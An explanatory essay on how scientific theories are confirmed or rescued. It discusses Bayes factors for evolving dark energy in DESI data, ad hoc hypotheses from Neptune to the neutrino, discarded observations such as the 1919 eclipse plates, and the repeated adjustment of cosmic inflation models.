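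Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that what Einstein learned in November 1915 was that his theory implied the advance of Mercury's perihelion. He did not know this until he had done the calculation, and finding it out could raise his confidence. This describes Einstein's position well, but it works less well for a student who hears about the theory and its success in the same lecture. She had no earlier confidence in relativity to raise, yet Mercury's orbit is as good a reason for her to believe the theory as it was for Einstein.

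We can also treat the probability of the evidence under a theory as a consequence of the theory, regardless of what anyone knows. Relativity implies a measurement near 42.9 whether or not the astronomer has already made it. This works well for relativity but less well for its rival, because the width of 50 came from a judgement about what was plausible. Some appeal to what people would have expected therefore seems unavoidable when a theory has free parameters.

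### Is dark energy changing?

Cosmologists now face a similar comparison. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call whatever causes this dark energy. In the standard model of cosmology its density never changes. Its pressure divided by its energy density, written *w*, is then exactly −1. The most widely used alternative lets *w* change with time:

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the size of the universe relative to today. This adds two free parameters, and setting *w*₀ to −1 and *w*ₐ to 0 gives back the standard model.

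The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies, and cosmologists use a characteristic distance in their pattern to trace how the universe has expanded. They combine these results with observations of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, and of type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose brightness indicates their distance. The two extra parameters improve the fit to the combined data.

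Researchers commonly report the improvement as a significance or a Bayes factor. The significance, measured in σ, reflects how often random errors alone would improve the fit this much if dark energy were constant. Three σ means about one time in 370, and particle physicists usually require five σ before they announce a discovery. The Bayes factor compares the marginal likelihoods of the two theories. *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy* (2025) recommends stating it as betting odds and letting readers decide whether they would take the bet.

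Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded*, calculated Bayes factors for DESI's second data release and compared them with the significances the DESI team had published. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, later merged two of the supernova collections into one of 2,884 supernovae and analysed them all in the same way. All the rows below include data from DESI and the microwave background.

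| Supernovae added | Significance of the change in dark energy | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1σ | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| Pantheon+ collection | 2.8σ | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
| Union3 collection | 3.8σ | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| Dark Energy Survey, original version | 4.2σ | 28 to 1 for changing |
| Dark Energy Survey, corrected version | 3.2σ | 1.3 to 1 for constant |
| Merged collection of 2,884 | 3.3σ | 1.6 to 1 for changing |

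The significance in the fifth row comes from a separate reanalysis by Brodie Popovic and colleagues, who used somewhat more microwave background data.

The last row shows why the two measures differ. With the best values of the two parameters, the data are about 900 times more probable than with constant dark energy. Random errors would produce an improvement this large about once in 900 times, which is the 3.3σ in the table. But Camilleri and colleagues allowed *w*₀ to range from −3 to −0.4 and *w*ₐ from −3 to 2. These ranges form a rectangle with an area of 13 on a graph of one parameter against the other, and the data confine the parameters to an area of about 0.02. The Occam factor is therefore about 1 in 650. Multiplying it by 900 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1 for changing dark energy, close to the 1.6 to 1 from the full calculation.

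The odds depend on the range here, as they did for Mercury. Ong and colleagues let *w*₀ go up to 1, which enlarges the rectangle's area to 20 and would bring the odds of 1.6 to 1 down to about even. A physicist with a theoretical reason to confine the two parameters to an area of 1 would get about 20 to 1 from the same data. There is currently no agreed theory of dark energy to supply such a reason.

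Statisticians call this conflict the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. A significance test can reject a simple theory while the Bayes factor favours it, because the penalty for a wide enough range of alternatives can outweigh any given improvement in fit. Ong and colleagues accept that the paradox has no generally accepted resolution. They argue that sensitivity to the range is a useful safeguard, since it makes researchers require stronger evidence before claiming a discovery. They also point out that a significance test measures how surprising the data are if dark energy is constant, not how probable it is that dark energy changes. Both points are fair, but odds that depend on an arbitrary rectangle of parameter values don't measure that probability either.

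The original supernova data from the Dark Energy Survey disagreed with DESI at nearly 3σ if dark energy was constant. Letting dark energy change removed most of the disagreement, so the Bayes factor favoured change by 28 to 1. Astronomers then improved the calibration of the supernova brightnesses and replaced an inaccurate approximation for the effect of dust. The disagreement fell to about 2σ, and the Bayes factor no longer favoured change. Ong and colleagues conclude that the two parameters that let dark energy change had been fitting a calibration error.

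That conclusion covers only one collection of supernovae, and corrections have also worked the other way. According to Camilleri and colleagues, new estimates of the masses of the galaxies containing the supernovae raised the significance for Pantheon+ from 2.8σ to 3.2σ and lowered it for Union3 from 3.8σ to 3.4σ. The collections now agree better than they did in 2025, with significances a little over 3σ.

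Other results from 2026 are similar. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, added measurements of hydrogen gas that absorbs the light of distant quasars, and found a 2.7σ preference for changing dark energy without supernovae and 3.2σ with them. *SPT-3G D1* (2026), which uses the South Pole Telescope's maps of the microwave background, reports a preference below 3σ for two of three supernova collections. In *Early against Late* (2026), the Bayes factor favours constant dark energy by about 10 to 1 once the microwave background is included. These analyses share much of their data, so their agreement near 3σ is not independent confirmation.

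More data should separate the two possibilities. If the present best fit is right, twice as much data of the same quality would square the factor of 900 but only halve the Occam factor. The odds for changing dark energy would rise from 1.6 to 1 now to roughly 700 to 1. If dark energy is constant, the improvement in fit should shrink instead. This calculation assumes that all the errors are random. In the merged supernova collection, uncertainties in calibration, dust and the like are already as large as the random ones, and observing more supernovae will not reduce them by itself.

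## Rescuing a theory with an added hypothesis

Most of the adjustments so far have changed a number. Scientists also rescue theories by adding a claim about the world, such as that there is another planet or that moving bodies shrink. They can always do this because a core theory gives a testable result only when combined with auxiliary hypotheses. If the result is wrong, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but logic alone is not enough to identify which one. A supporter of the core theory can therefore blame an auxiliary hypothesis and replace it.

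After Galileo saw mountains on the Moon through his telescope, Lodovico delle Colombe defended Aristotle's view that the Moon was a perfect sphere by suggesting that a smooth, transparent crystal covered them. Galileo replied that he would accept the crystal if he could pile it on top of the mountains, which would make them many times higher than they looked. In 1846 astronomers rescued Newton's law of gravity by proposing a planet nobody had recognised, and then found it. Both the crystal and the planet were ad hoc hypotheses in the sense that someone added them to remove one particular conflict with data (*ad hoc* is Latin for "for this"). Philosophers have tried to say what else was wrong with the crystal.

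### Neptune

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, and it soon strayed from its calculated path. By 1832 it was half a minute of arc behind, and by 1844 two minutes, at a time when astronomers expected errors of a few seconds. *Popper, Refutation and 'Avoidance' of Refutation* (Bamford, 1989) reviews the explanations they considered. A collision with a comet around 1781 would have moved Uranus from one ellipse to another, but Le Verrier showed that no single ellipse fitted even the later observations. A fluid that resisted the planet's motion should have had visible effects elsewhere in the solar system. A moon heavy enough to pull Uranus off course would have been hard to miss. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) reports that Friedrich Bessel suggested in the 1820s that the strength of gravity might vary from one body to another, but experiments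 contradicted this.

There could still have been another planet somewhat beyond Uranus. Uranus is just visible to the naked eye, yet astronomers had recorded it as a star at least 22 times before Herschel noticed it was something else. Neptune is about six times fainter, and nobody had looked for a planet there. Bamford argues that astronomers had assumed only for convenience that no unknown planet was disturbing Uranus. Since they had no good reason to believe this, the errors in Uranus's predicted position were never strong evidence against Newton's law.

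Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently calculated where the planet should be. Johann Galle found it from Berlin on 23 September 1846. *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that its longitude was 52 minutes of arc, less than one degree, from Le Verrier's figure.

Le Verrier and Adams calculated Neptune's orbit much less accurately than its direction. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), they put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 and 37 times the Earth's, respectively, when the true figure is 30. By Kepler's third law, Le Verrier's planet would take 217 years to orbit the Sun, whereas Neptune takes 165. The Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce therefore called the discovery "a happy accident". *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) counters with a 1946 analysis by André Danjon, which found that both calculated orbits were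 too large on average but came close to Neptune's real path in the years when its pull on Uranus mattered. The discrepancies in Uranus's position determined Neptune's direction well but its average distance poorly.

### What makes a rescue objectionable?

Popper said that an added hypothesis is ad hoc if someone introduces it to explain a particular difficulty and it cannot be tested independently of that difficulty. The Neptune hypothesis was not ad hoc in this sense, because anyone with a good telescope could look for the planet. Popper also thought that ad hoc hypotheses are circular, since the anomaly they explain is the only reason to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Bamford's reply that this is not circular, because explaining a fact is different from being evidence for a claim. A footprint may be our only evidence that someone crossed the garden, but the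 crossing still explains the footprint.

Some rescues that Popper's test should rule out also pass it. Bamford points out that Colombe's crystal was testable, since one could climb on Galileo's Moon but not on Colombe's. Barnes describes someone who believes that all bread is nourishing, learns that the bread from one region of France is poisonous, and then believes that all bread except that region's is nourishing. The new belief has a testable consequence about the region's next loaf. Popper himself noticed that anyone can make a hypothesis testable by attaching an unrelated claim that nobody has checked.

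Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston, but metals gain weight when roasted. Late in the century, the German chemist Friedrich Gren and others suggested that phlogiston has negative weight. Heating a roasted metal with charcoal turns it back into ordinary metal, which on this theory means that it regains phlogiston and should become lighter. It does, but that is only the original anomaly in reverse. Wood, however, loses weight when it burns, and so does charcoal, which chemists thought was especially rich in phlogiston. A defender could say that burning wood also gives off something of ordinary weight, but then the theory would allow any substance to gain or lose weight. Barnes notes that even some believers in phlogiston found the idea unconvincing. Lavoisier instead explained the gain by proposing that the metal takes up part of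 the air, which has weight that chemists could measure.

Zahar distinguished three senses of "ad hoc" in 1973. A change to a theory is ad hoc in the first sense if the amended theory has no new consequences, as in Popper's definition. It is ad hoc in the second sense if the amended theory has new consequences but none have been confirmed, because they are untested or false. It is ad hoc in the third sense if it does not fit the ideas that guide scientists in developing the theory. Negative weight is ad hoc in the second sense and probably in the third. The third sense is the hardest to apply because scientists can disagree about what those guiding ideas are.

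The philosophers Peter Lipton and Marc Lange describe a similar fault more precisely. Two claims form an arbitrary conjunction if learning that one is true gives no reason to believe the other. Lipton wrote that a theory forced to fit awkward data becomes "more like an arbitrary conjunction, less like a unified theory", and Lange developed the point with an argument about coin tosses. The amended belief about bread is an example, because finding good loaves elsewhere gives no reason to believe that the French region's bread is poisonous, or vice versa. By contrast, Newton's law and the hypothesis of a new planet are connected, because the law determines how a planet of a given mass and orbit will disturb Uranus. Finding Neptune near its predicted place was therefore evidence for both. A conjunction can stop being arbitrary. If the region's grain turned out to carry a poisonous fungus, that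 would explain the exception and extend it to infected grain anywhere.

Jarrett Leplin argued in 1975 that when scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc, they suspect that the theory it rescues has deeper faults, which cause several problems, and that the hypothesis hides one of these problems without correcting the faults. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, objects that this account cannot apply to a theory with only one known problem. Leplin had in mind cases such as the ether theory of light, which had several.

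### The shrinking of moving bodies

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through an ether that fills space and that the Earth moves through it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent two beams of light along arms at right angles and back again. For arms of length *L*, an Earth moving through the ether at speed *v*, and light moving at speed *c*, the round trips should take

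along the Earth's motion: (2*L*/*c*) / (1 − *v*²/*c*²)

across it: (2*L*/*c*) / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

Turning the apparatus should have swapped which arm the light took longer to cross, shifting the interference fringes. Michelson and Morley found no shift of the expected size. George FitzGerald in 1889, and Hendrik Lorentz independently a few years later, suggested that bodies moving through the ether shrink along their direction of motion by the factor √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which would make the two travel times equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, the planet would be only about six centimetres shorter.

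Einstein later criticised the hypothesis as ad hoc, and Michelson found it artificial. Popper offered it as an example of a rescue with no independent consequences, but the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum showed in 1959 that it had one. If the arms have different lengths, *L*₁ and *L*₂, then even with the contraction the two times differ by

2(*L*₁ − *L*₂) / [*c*√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)]

which depends on *v*. The Earth's speed through the ether should vary as it spins and as it goes round the Sun, so the fringes should drift over the day and the year. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike reported in 1932 that they did not. Popper accepted Grünbaum's point and suggested that hypotheses could be ad hoc to different degrees. Bamford rejects this, because a hypothesis either has an independent test or has none.

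The experiment ruled out contraction alone, but not contraction combined with a slowing of the vibrations in moving atoms, which cancels the drift. Lorentz's later theory included both effects, and in Einstein's relativity both follow from general principles.

Schindler argues that Einstein and Michelson objected to the lack of any reason for the contraction, not to the lack of a test. Lorentz had offered a partial reason in 1895. He wrote that if the forces that hold molecules together pass through the ether as electric forces do, motion might alter them in the same way, though he admitted that he had no reason to assume it. He told Einstein in 1915 that the hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed this argument, even though he had thought of it only afterwards.

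Schindler concludes that a hypothesis added to save a theory is ad hoc when neither that theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe it. His clearest example is from Ptolemaic astronomy. Mercury never appears more than about 28 degrees from the Sun, and Venus never more than about 47. To account for this, Ptolemy's followers had to keep the centres of these planets' epicycles on the line from the Earth to the Sun, and nothing in their theory explained why. In Copernicus's theory, both planets travel inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear far from the Sun.

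### Pauli's neutrino

In beta decay a radioactive nucleus emits an electron. Nuclei of one kind lose a fixed amount of energy, so if the electron carried all of it away, every electron would have the same energy. But experiments showed that the electrons' energies ranged widely, up to a maximum. The total spin, which measures a kind of rotation, also seemed to differ before and after the decay. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that a light particle with no electric charge, now called the neutrino, carried off the missing energy and spin.

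Popper wrote that Pauli knew his neutrino hypothesis was ad hoc and at first had no hope of independent evidence for it. In 1934 Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that neutrinos would pass through matter so easily that detecting one seemed impossible in practice. Clyde Cowan, Frederick Reines and their colleagues detected them in 1956 beside a nuclear reactor, a far stronger source than any available in 1930. Popper took the case as a warning against condemning ad hoc hypotheses too severely. Bamford replies that Popper had changed the meaning of "testable", and that by Popper's original definition the neutrino was never ad hoc, because it could always be tested in principle.

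*Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* (2026) defines an ad hoc hypothesis as one devised for a single explanatory purpose, with no deeper reach, and calls Pauli's neutrino hypothesis "certainly" ad hoc. That seems too harsh, because one particle accounted for both the energy and the spin missing from beta decay. The electrons' maximum energy also equalled the energy the nucleus lost, as expected if an unseen particle takes a varying share. If energy were not conserved, there would be no reason for such a maximum. In 1934 Enrico Fermi built the neutrino into a theory that also explained the shape of the electrons' energy spectrum. Physicists therefore had good evidence for the neutrino two decades before they detected it.

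### Is there a general test?

The next table applies the tests to the four cases.

| Hypothesis | Independent consequence | What observers found | Reason in accepted theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet beyond Uranus (1846) | A planet near a stated place | Neptune, within one degree | Yes, Newton's law |
| Phlogiston with negative weight (late 1700s) | Wood and charcoal gain weight when they burn | They lose it | None |
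| Contraction of moving bodies (1889) | Fringes drift if the arms are unequal | No drift (1932) | A weak one |
| Neutrino (1930) | A particle that sometimes strikes matter | Detected in 1956 | Yes, conservation of energy and spin |

None of these hypotheses is ad hoc by Popper's test, since each has an independent consequence. The phlogiston and contraction hypotheses are ad hoc in Zahar's second sense, but so was Neptune until the night Galle found it. Only the last column matches the usual judgments of these cases, and scientists could have filled it in when each hypothesis was new. But Le Verrier's Vulcan would also pass that column's test, since Newton's law connected Vulcan to Mercury exactly as it connected Neptune to Uranus.

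A hypothesis can still seem ad hoc after the object it added is found. The Higgs mechanism gives particles their masses in the Standard Model. Before CERN discovered the Higgs boson in 2012, some physicists called the mechanism ad hoc, partly because it leaves many masses as free parameters. The discovery explained none of those masses, so Schindler thinks the mechanism is still ad hoc, although it now has independent support.

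Bamford doubts that we need a general test. In ordinary speech "ad hoc" means "for this purpose", and often "contrived" as well. Popper added "untestable", and Bamford shows that he and his followers shifted between these meanings. Negative weight was a bad hypothesis because it was implausible and some of its consequences were false, so calling it ad hoc adds nothing to the explanation. The historian and philosopher of science Christopher Hunt goes further in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses* (2012). He argues that the term is meaningless because scientists apply it according to their individual aesthetic sense and later data can reverse their judgment.

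Schindler replies that disagreement may only show that some scientists are mistaken. In *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, he also surveyed 492 scientists and 86 philosophers about ad hoc hypotheses. About a quarter of the scientists said that nobody should ever use them, and most of the rest accepted them only under certain circumstances, such as when there is no alternative. About 60 per cent of the scientists and two thirds of the philosophers agreed that a lack of independent support marks a hypothesis as ad hoc. So most scientists do not regard ad hocness as a matter of taste. But the survey asked about ad hoc hypotheses in general, and people who share a definition can still disagree about a particular case, which is the problem Hunt raises.

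### Throwing out awkward data

A theorist can also remove a conflict by rejecting the measurement, which adds the hypothesis that an instrument or observer was at fault. Alexis Bouvard did this when he calculated tables for Uranus in 1821. By then at least seventeen observations had been found from before the planet's discovery in 1781, made by astronomers who had taken it for a star. No orbit came close to fitting both the old observations and the new ones, so Bouvard dropped the old ones. This implied that four astronomers had made uncharacteristic errors whenever they observed Uranus. Later work showed that the old observations were accurate, and Le Verrier used them in the calculations that led to the discovery of Neptune.

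The eclipse observations of 1919 are a harder case. General relativity predicted that starlight passing the Sun's edge would bend by 1.75 arc-seconds, twice the value calculated from Newton's theory. British astronomers photographed the eclipse from Sobral in Brazil and from the island of Príncipe off West Africa. One telescope at Sobral gave 1.98 arc-seconds, and Eddington's plates from Príncipe gave 1.61. A second telescope at Sobral gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but its star images were blurred. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, and his colleagues blamed the blurring on the Sun's heat, which they thought had distorted the mirror that directed light into the telescope, and they gave that telescope's plates little weight.

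Mayo has defended the astronomers' decision to discount the blurred plates, on the grounds that the fault showed in the photographs themselves and left no reliable way to estimate the error, so the plates could not support either theory. The astronomers did know which theory the plates favoured when they decided how much weight to give them, and Eddington already believed in relativity. But the observers at Sobral had noted the change of focus, and blamed the mirror, within a day of the eclipse and long before anyone had measured a deflection, so they did not invent the fault to get rid of the result.

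The hypothesis of a distorted mirror also had consequences that others could check. The figure of 0.93 came from assuming that the distortion had changed the scale of the photographs. On the assumption that it had only blurred the images, the same plates gave about 1.5. In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the plates, made with a modern machine, that gave 1.55 ± 0.34. That agrees with relativity and is two standard errors from the Newtonian value. Bouvard's hypothesis was much weaker, because his only sign of a fault in the old observations was that they did not fit.

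### Choosing examples with hindsight

The proposals of Neptune and the neutrino shared several features that scientists could see at the time. Each protected a principle that had succeeded in a great many other cases, and that principle determined how the new object would behave. Existing observations did not rule out either object, since nobody had searched beyond Uranus and no instrument of 1930 could have detected a neutrino.

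These features made it reasonable to look but did not guarantee success, since Vulcan had most of them too. *Dark Matter in Zwicky's Cosmology* remarks that people now present Neptune as a great prediction and Vulcan as an ad hoc hypothesis. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis*, Neptune is still the only planet in the solar system that astronomers have found from its effect on the motion of other bodies.

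Philosophers who test their definitions on famous cases therefore risk defining "ad hoc" as "unsuccessful". Some later described the Neptune hypothesis as ad hoc until Galle saw the planet, but Schindler, following Leplin, finds no evidence that any astronomer of the time thought it ad hoc.

Judgements that scientists made before the outcome was known are better evidence. Lorentz and Michelson were uneasy about the contraction, and Popper reports that Pauli was at first far from happy about the neutrino. Neutrinos exist and relativity keeps the contraction, so this unease was a poor guide to whether the added thing was real. It was, however, a good sign that a theory was missing in each case. Einstein supplied the one for the contraction in 1905, and Fermi supplied the one for the neutrino in 1934.

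## Two cosmological theories that have been adjusted repeatedly

Neptune rescued Newton's law of gravity in a single step. Scientists revise other theories dozens of times, and Lakatos thought that one should then judge the whole series. He called a series of theories with the same hard core a research programme. Duerr and Wolf (2023), in *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate*, list four things that he required of each revision:

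- it follows the programme's own plan for developing the theory;
- it keeps the successes of the version it replaces;
- it predicts some new fact;
- observers find at least some of what it predicts.

A programme is progressive if its revisions meet all four requirements. Otherwise it is degenerating, even if it agrees with every known result. Lakatos warned that a new programme may need decades to succeed, and that his test can be used to judge a programme's record but not its prospects.

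Cosmologists have argued for more than forty years about two theories that have been adjusted repeatedly, inflation and MOND. Inflation describes the universe's first moments. MOND (Modified Newtonian Dynamics) changes the law of gravity to explain the rotation of galaxies without unseen "dark" matter. Supporters of dark matter have also made adjustments.

### Inflation and its first predictions

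Cosmic inflation is the hypothesis that the universe expanded enormously and almost exponentially during a tiny fraction of its first second. In most versions, a field called the inflaton caused this expansion, and its energy density stayed nearly constant as space grew. A curve called the inflaton potential gives this energy density for each value of the field. The field moves slowly along the curve until it reaches a steep part. Inflation then ends, and the field's energy turns into hot matter and radiation.

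Alan Guth proposed inflation in 1981 to explain some peculiarities of the universe. *The Virtues of Pursuit-Worthy Speculation* (Wolf and Duerr, 2023) describes the two that matter most here. The first is that space is very nearly flat, or Euclidean, on large scales. In ordinary expansion any curvature becomes more important with time, so the density of the universe must have matched the value for flatness to about one part in 10¹⁶ when the first nuclei formed. The second is that the cosmic microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, although distant parts of the sky would never have been in contact without inflation.

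The importance of curvature is proportional to 1/(*aH*)², where *a* is the size of the universe and *H* its rate of expansion. During inflation *H* hardly changes, so if *a* grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) sixty times, which cosmologists call sixty e-folds, the importance of curvature shrinks by a factor of e¹²⁰, or about 10⁵². Regions now far apart also began close enough together to reach the same temperature.

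Guth designed the theory to explain these facts, so its agreement with them was accommodation. But in 1981 astronomers knew the density of the universe only roughly, and inflation required it to be almost exactly the value that makes space flat. The expansion should also have stretched quantum fluctuations in the inflaton into small variations in density, from which galaxies later grew. These variations should be nearly equally strong at all sizes. Cosmologists measure this with the spectral index, *n*ₛ, which is 1 if the strength is the same at every size. The measured value is about 0.97, so the strength falls by about 7 per cent for each tenfold reduction in size.

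Martin, Ringeval and Vennin (2024), in *Cosmic Inflation at the Crossroads*, stress that theorists predicted a spectral index close to but not exactly 1 before anyone could measure it accurately enough to check. Within the standard model of cosmology, the data now exclude a value of exactly 1 by more than ten standard deviations.

### The open universes of the 1990s

In the 1990s most estimates put the density of matter at about 30 per cent of the value needed for a flat universe. That suggested an open universe, in which space curves like a saddle, and theorists built versions of inflation to match. In these versions, a long first stage of inflation makes space smooth. A bubble then forms, and a shorter second stage inflates it into our universe. The space inside the bubble is open, and the length of the second stage determines how close to flat it gets.

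That length was in effect a free parameter, and small changes in it would greatly change the density today. Suppose that, in a universe without dark energy, a certain length leads to a density today of 30 per cent of the critical density. One more e-fold would divide the curvature by e², about 7.4, and give a density of 76 per cent. A second extra e-fold would give 96 per cent. One e-fold fewer than the original length would give about 5 per cent.

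In 1997, Barrow and Liddle wrote in *Can Inflation be Falsified?* that fifteen years of exploring inflation's possible outcomes had invariably weakened its original predictions. Andrei Linde, one of the theory's founders, even argued that an open universe would support inflation as strongly as a flat one would, because nobody knew any other way to make an open universe uniform.

Around 2000, observations of the microwave background showed that space is flat, as originally predicted. Dark energy makes up most of the density that astronomers had been missing, and current measurements put the contribution of curvature at 0.0007 ± 0.0019 of the total. The theorists who revised the prediction had been fitting it to an incomplete estimate of the universe's density.

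Flatness supports inflation a little less than it would if inflation could not have been made to fit an open universe. If the open versions had a tenth of the theory's probability beforehand, flatness supports inflation nine tenths as strongly as it would if every version required a flat universe. The difference is small because inflation needed a very special arrangement to produce an open universe.

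Some results would have ruled out every version of inflation then known. Inflation dilutes any overall rotation of the universe, and the inflaton cannot create more, so Barrow and Liddle thought that signs of large-scale rotation would be the most decisive evidence against it. They also considered the sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe. Inflation starts all the waves of a given length in step, which should produce a regular series of peaks in a graph of the microwave background's variations against their size. A rival theory attributed the variations to thin filaments of energy called cosmic strings, and it seemed likely to give no such peaks. Barrow and Liddle calculated that, to imitate the pattern from cosmic strings, inflation would need a spectral index that swung between about −4 and 6 from one size to the next, which is impossible while space is inflating. Observers later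 found the regular peaks expected from inflation.

### Can inflation fit anything?

Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves. Cosmologists write *r* for their strength relative to the variations in density. In the simplest versions the inflaton's energy rises as a power of the field, and *r* is between about 0.1 and 0.3. By 2013 data from the Planck satellite and other instruments disfavoured these versions and favoured those with plateau potentials, in which the energy is almost level over a wide range of the field and *r* is much smaller.

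Ijjas, Steinhardt and Loeb (2014), in *Inflationary schism after Planck2013*, argued that textbook inflation, which they called "classic" inflation, was in trouble. They, including Steinhardt, who had helped develop the theory, accused its defenders of moving to a "postmodern" inflation in which theorists can choose the potential, the conditions before inflation and the measure to suit the data. The measure is a rule for assigning probabilities to different regions of space. Theorists need one because many versions of inflation never stop everywhere, and create endless regions with different properties. According to Ijjas and colleagues, adjusting the potential alone is enough to match any outcome of the standard cosmological observations, even with a single field and three parameters.

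Ijjas and Steinhardt (2015), in *Implications of Planck2015 for inflationary, ekpyrotic and anamorphic bouncing cosmologies*, extended the charge to the spectral index. Inflation happens whenever a quantity called ε, which measures how quickly the expansion rate falls, is less than 1. The index depends on it as follows, with *N* the number of e-folds still to come:

1 − *n*ₛ = 2ε − d(ln ε)/d*N*

The observed index requires ε to be less than about 0.03, a small part of the allowed range. They concluded that model-builders put near-uniformity into inflation by hand. Steinhardt and others had once argued that ε = 1/*N* was a natural choice. But *r* is about 16ε, so sixty e-folds before the end of inflation this choice gives *r* = 0.27, which the data exclude. The objection is fair to inflation in general but less so to its best-known plateau model, which Alexei Starobinsky published in 1980.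 In that model, the shape of the potential makes ε about 3/(4*N*²), which is tiny, so nobody has to set it.

Guth, David Kaiser and Yasunori Nomura replied to the critics that current ideas in high-energy physics make complicated potentials plausible, and that nobody knows the conditions before inflation. They admitted that there was no convincing rule for assigning probabilities to the regions. But they held that simple models of inflation have generic consequences, and that observations had confirmed all of them.

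Martin and colleagues accept that theorists can always revise inflation, but answer that the same is true of quantum field theory, since physicists can add a field to it whenever someone discovers a particle. It makes no sense to test that framework as a whole, but particular theories within it, such as the Standard Model, can be tested. Martin and colleagues did the same for inflation by calculating the marginal likelihoods of 287 single-field versions. The data strongly disfavoured more than 40 per cent of them and put about a fifth in the most probable group.

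This is a good answer to the claim that no version can fail, but a weaker one to the claim that the core theory can't, because theorists can replace versions that fail. The catalogue that Martin and colleagues used had grown by 113 versions since 2013, and the data strongly disfavoured roughly the same number. The comparison with the Standard Model is also limited, because thousands of measurements test that model's twenty or so parameters. Single-field inflation has to match few numbers beyond the overall strength of the variations, mainly *n*ₛ and an upper limit on *r*, so a version with two or three parameters of its own may have nothing left to predict.

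The two sides are partly talking about different results, and inflation was not equally free to fit all of them:

| Result | What inflation implies | Could a version have fitted the opposite? | What observers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of space | Flat, in most versions | Yes, the open versions | Flat |
| Peaks in the microwave background | A regular series | No | A regular series |
| Large-scale rotation | None | No | None so far |
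| Spectral index | Near 1, in simple versions | Yes, over a wide range | About 0.97 |
| Gravitational waves | No fixed strength | Yes | *r* below about 0.034 |

### A spectral index that moved in 2025

Starobinsky's model became a favourite because it gives definite values, *n*ₛ = 1 − 2/*N* and *r* ≈ 12/*N*², where *N* is the number of e-folds between the moment when the observed variations formed and the end of inflation. *N* depends on how inflation ended, and theorists usually put it between 50 and 60, so *n*ₛ should be between 0.960 and 0.967. Planck's 2018 value was 0.965 ± 0.004, and Starobinsky had not adjusted anything to match it.

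In 2025 the team behind the Atacama Cosmology Telescope in Chile published new maps of the microwave background. *The implications of inflation for the last ACT* (2025) reports a spectral index of 0.9743 ± 0.0034 from these maps combined with data from Planck and the DESI galaxy survey. The team's own analysis, *The Atacama Cosmology Telescope* (2025), puts Starobinsky's model about two standard deviations, or slightly more, from the data.

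Theorists responded quickly, and by December McDonough and Ferreira (2025), in *The spectrum of nₛ constraints from DESI and CMB data*, cited 58 papers in what they called a flurry of model building. Drees and Xu (2025), in *Refined Predictions for Starobinsky Inflation and Post-inflationary Constraints in Light of ACT*, left the model unchanged and calculated its predictions more accurately, which kept it within two standard deviations if *N* is at least about 60. *Two-parameter continuous deformation of Starobinsky inflation* (2026) adds two parameters to the model so that it can match either the Planck result or the new one. *The fate of Quasi-Exponential inflation in the light of ACT-DR6* (2025) presents a different model, which naturally gives a higher index, as a possible winner. *ACT stands for Awkward Cosmology Theories* (2026) studies extra terms in Starobinsky's law of gravity and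 concludes that the terms which raise the index enough make the model depend on fine-tuning.

The new value may not be a fact about inflation at all. McDonough and Ferreira compared the results from each telescope with and without DESI:

| Data | Spectral index | With DESI |
|---|---|---|
| Planck | 0.9638 ± 0.0040 | 0.9690 ± 0.0035 |
| Atacama Cosmology Telescope | 0.9666 ± 0.0076 | 0.9767 ± 0.0068 |
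| South Pole Telescope | 0.948 ± 0.012 | 0.955 ± 0.012 |
| All three | 0.9693 ± 0.0029 | 0.9737 ± 0.0025 |

Every result in the middle column is compatible with Starobinsky's model. DESI measures distances that depend on the density of matter, not the index itself, and its distances disagree with those inferred from the three telescopes' data at 2.8σ. In fits to the microwave background, a lower density of matter goes with a higher index, so adding DESI's data, which favor a lower density, raises the index. Some cosmologists explain the same disagreement by letting dark energy change over time. If the disagreement comes from an error in one set of data, the revised models of inflation fit that error.

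Loosening assumptions elsewhere can also save Starobinsky's model. Hložek (2026), in *Current and Future Constraints on the Primordial Power Spectrum*, reports that the data exclude it at about 95 per cent confidence in the usual six-parameter model of cosmology. With three more parameters, for the neutrinos' masses, the number of light particles and a drift in the index, the index is 0.9758 ± 0.0064 and the data no longer exclude Starobinsky's model. The measured value barely changes, but its uncertainty roughly doubles. *Inflation in a nutshell* (2026) calls it an open question whether the data require a higher index.

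Balkenhol, Camphuis and colleagues (2025), in *Inflation at the End of 2025*, show how easily some models can follow the data either way. In one class, which Renata Kallosh and Linde described in 2022, the index is

*n*ₛ = 1 − 2(*k* + 1) / [*N*(*k* + 2)]

where *k* sets the shape of the potential. With *k* = 2, an *N* of 47 gives the 0.968 that Balkenhol and colleagues found from the microwave background alone, and an *N* of 55 gives the 0.973 that they found with DESI. Other values of *k* stretch the range to anything from 0.960 to about 0.983. A third parameter sets *r*, which can be as small as one likes.

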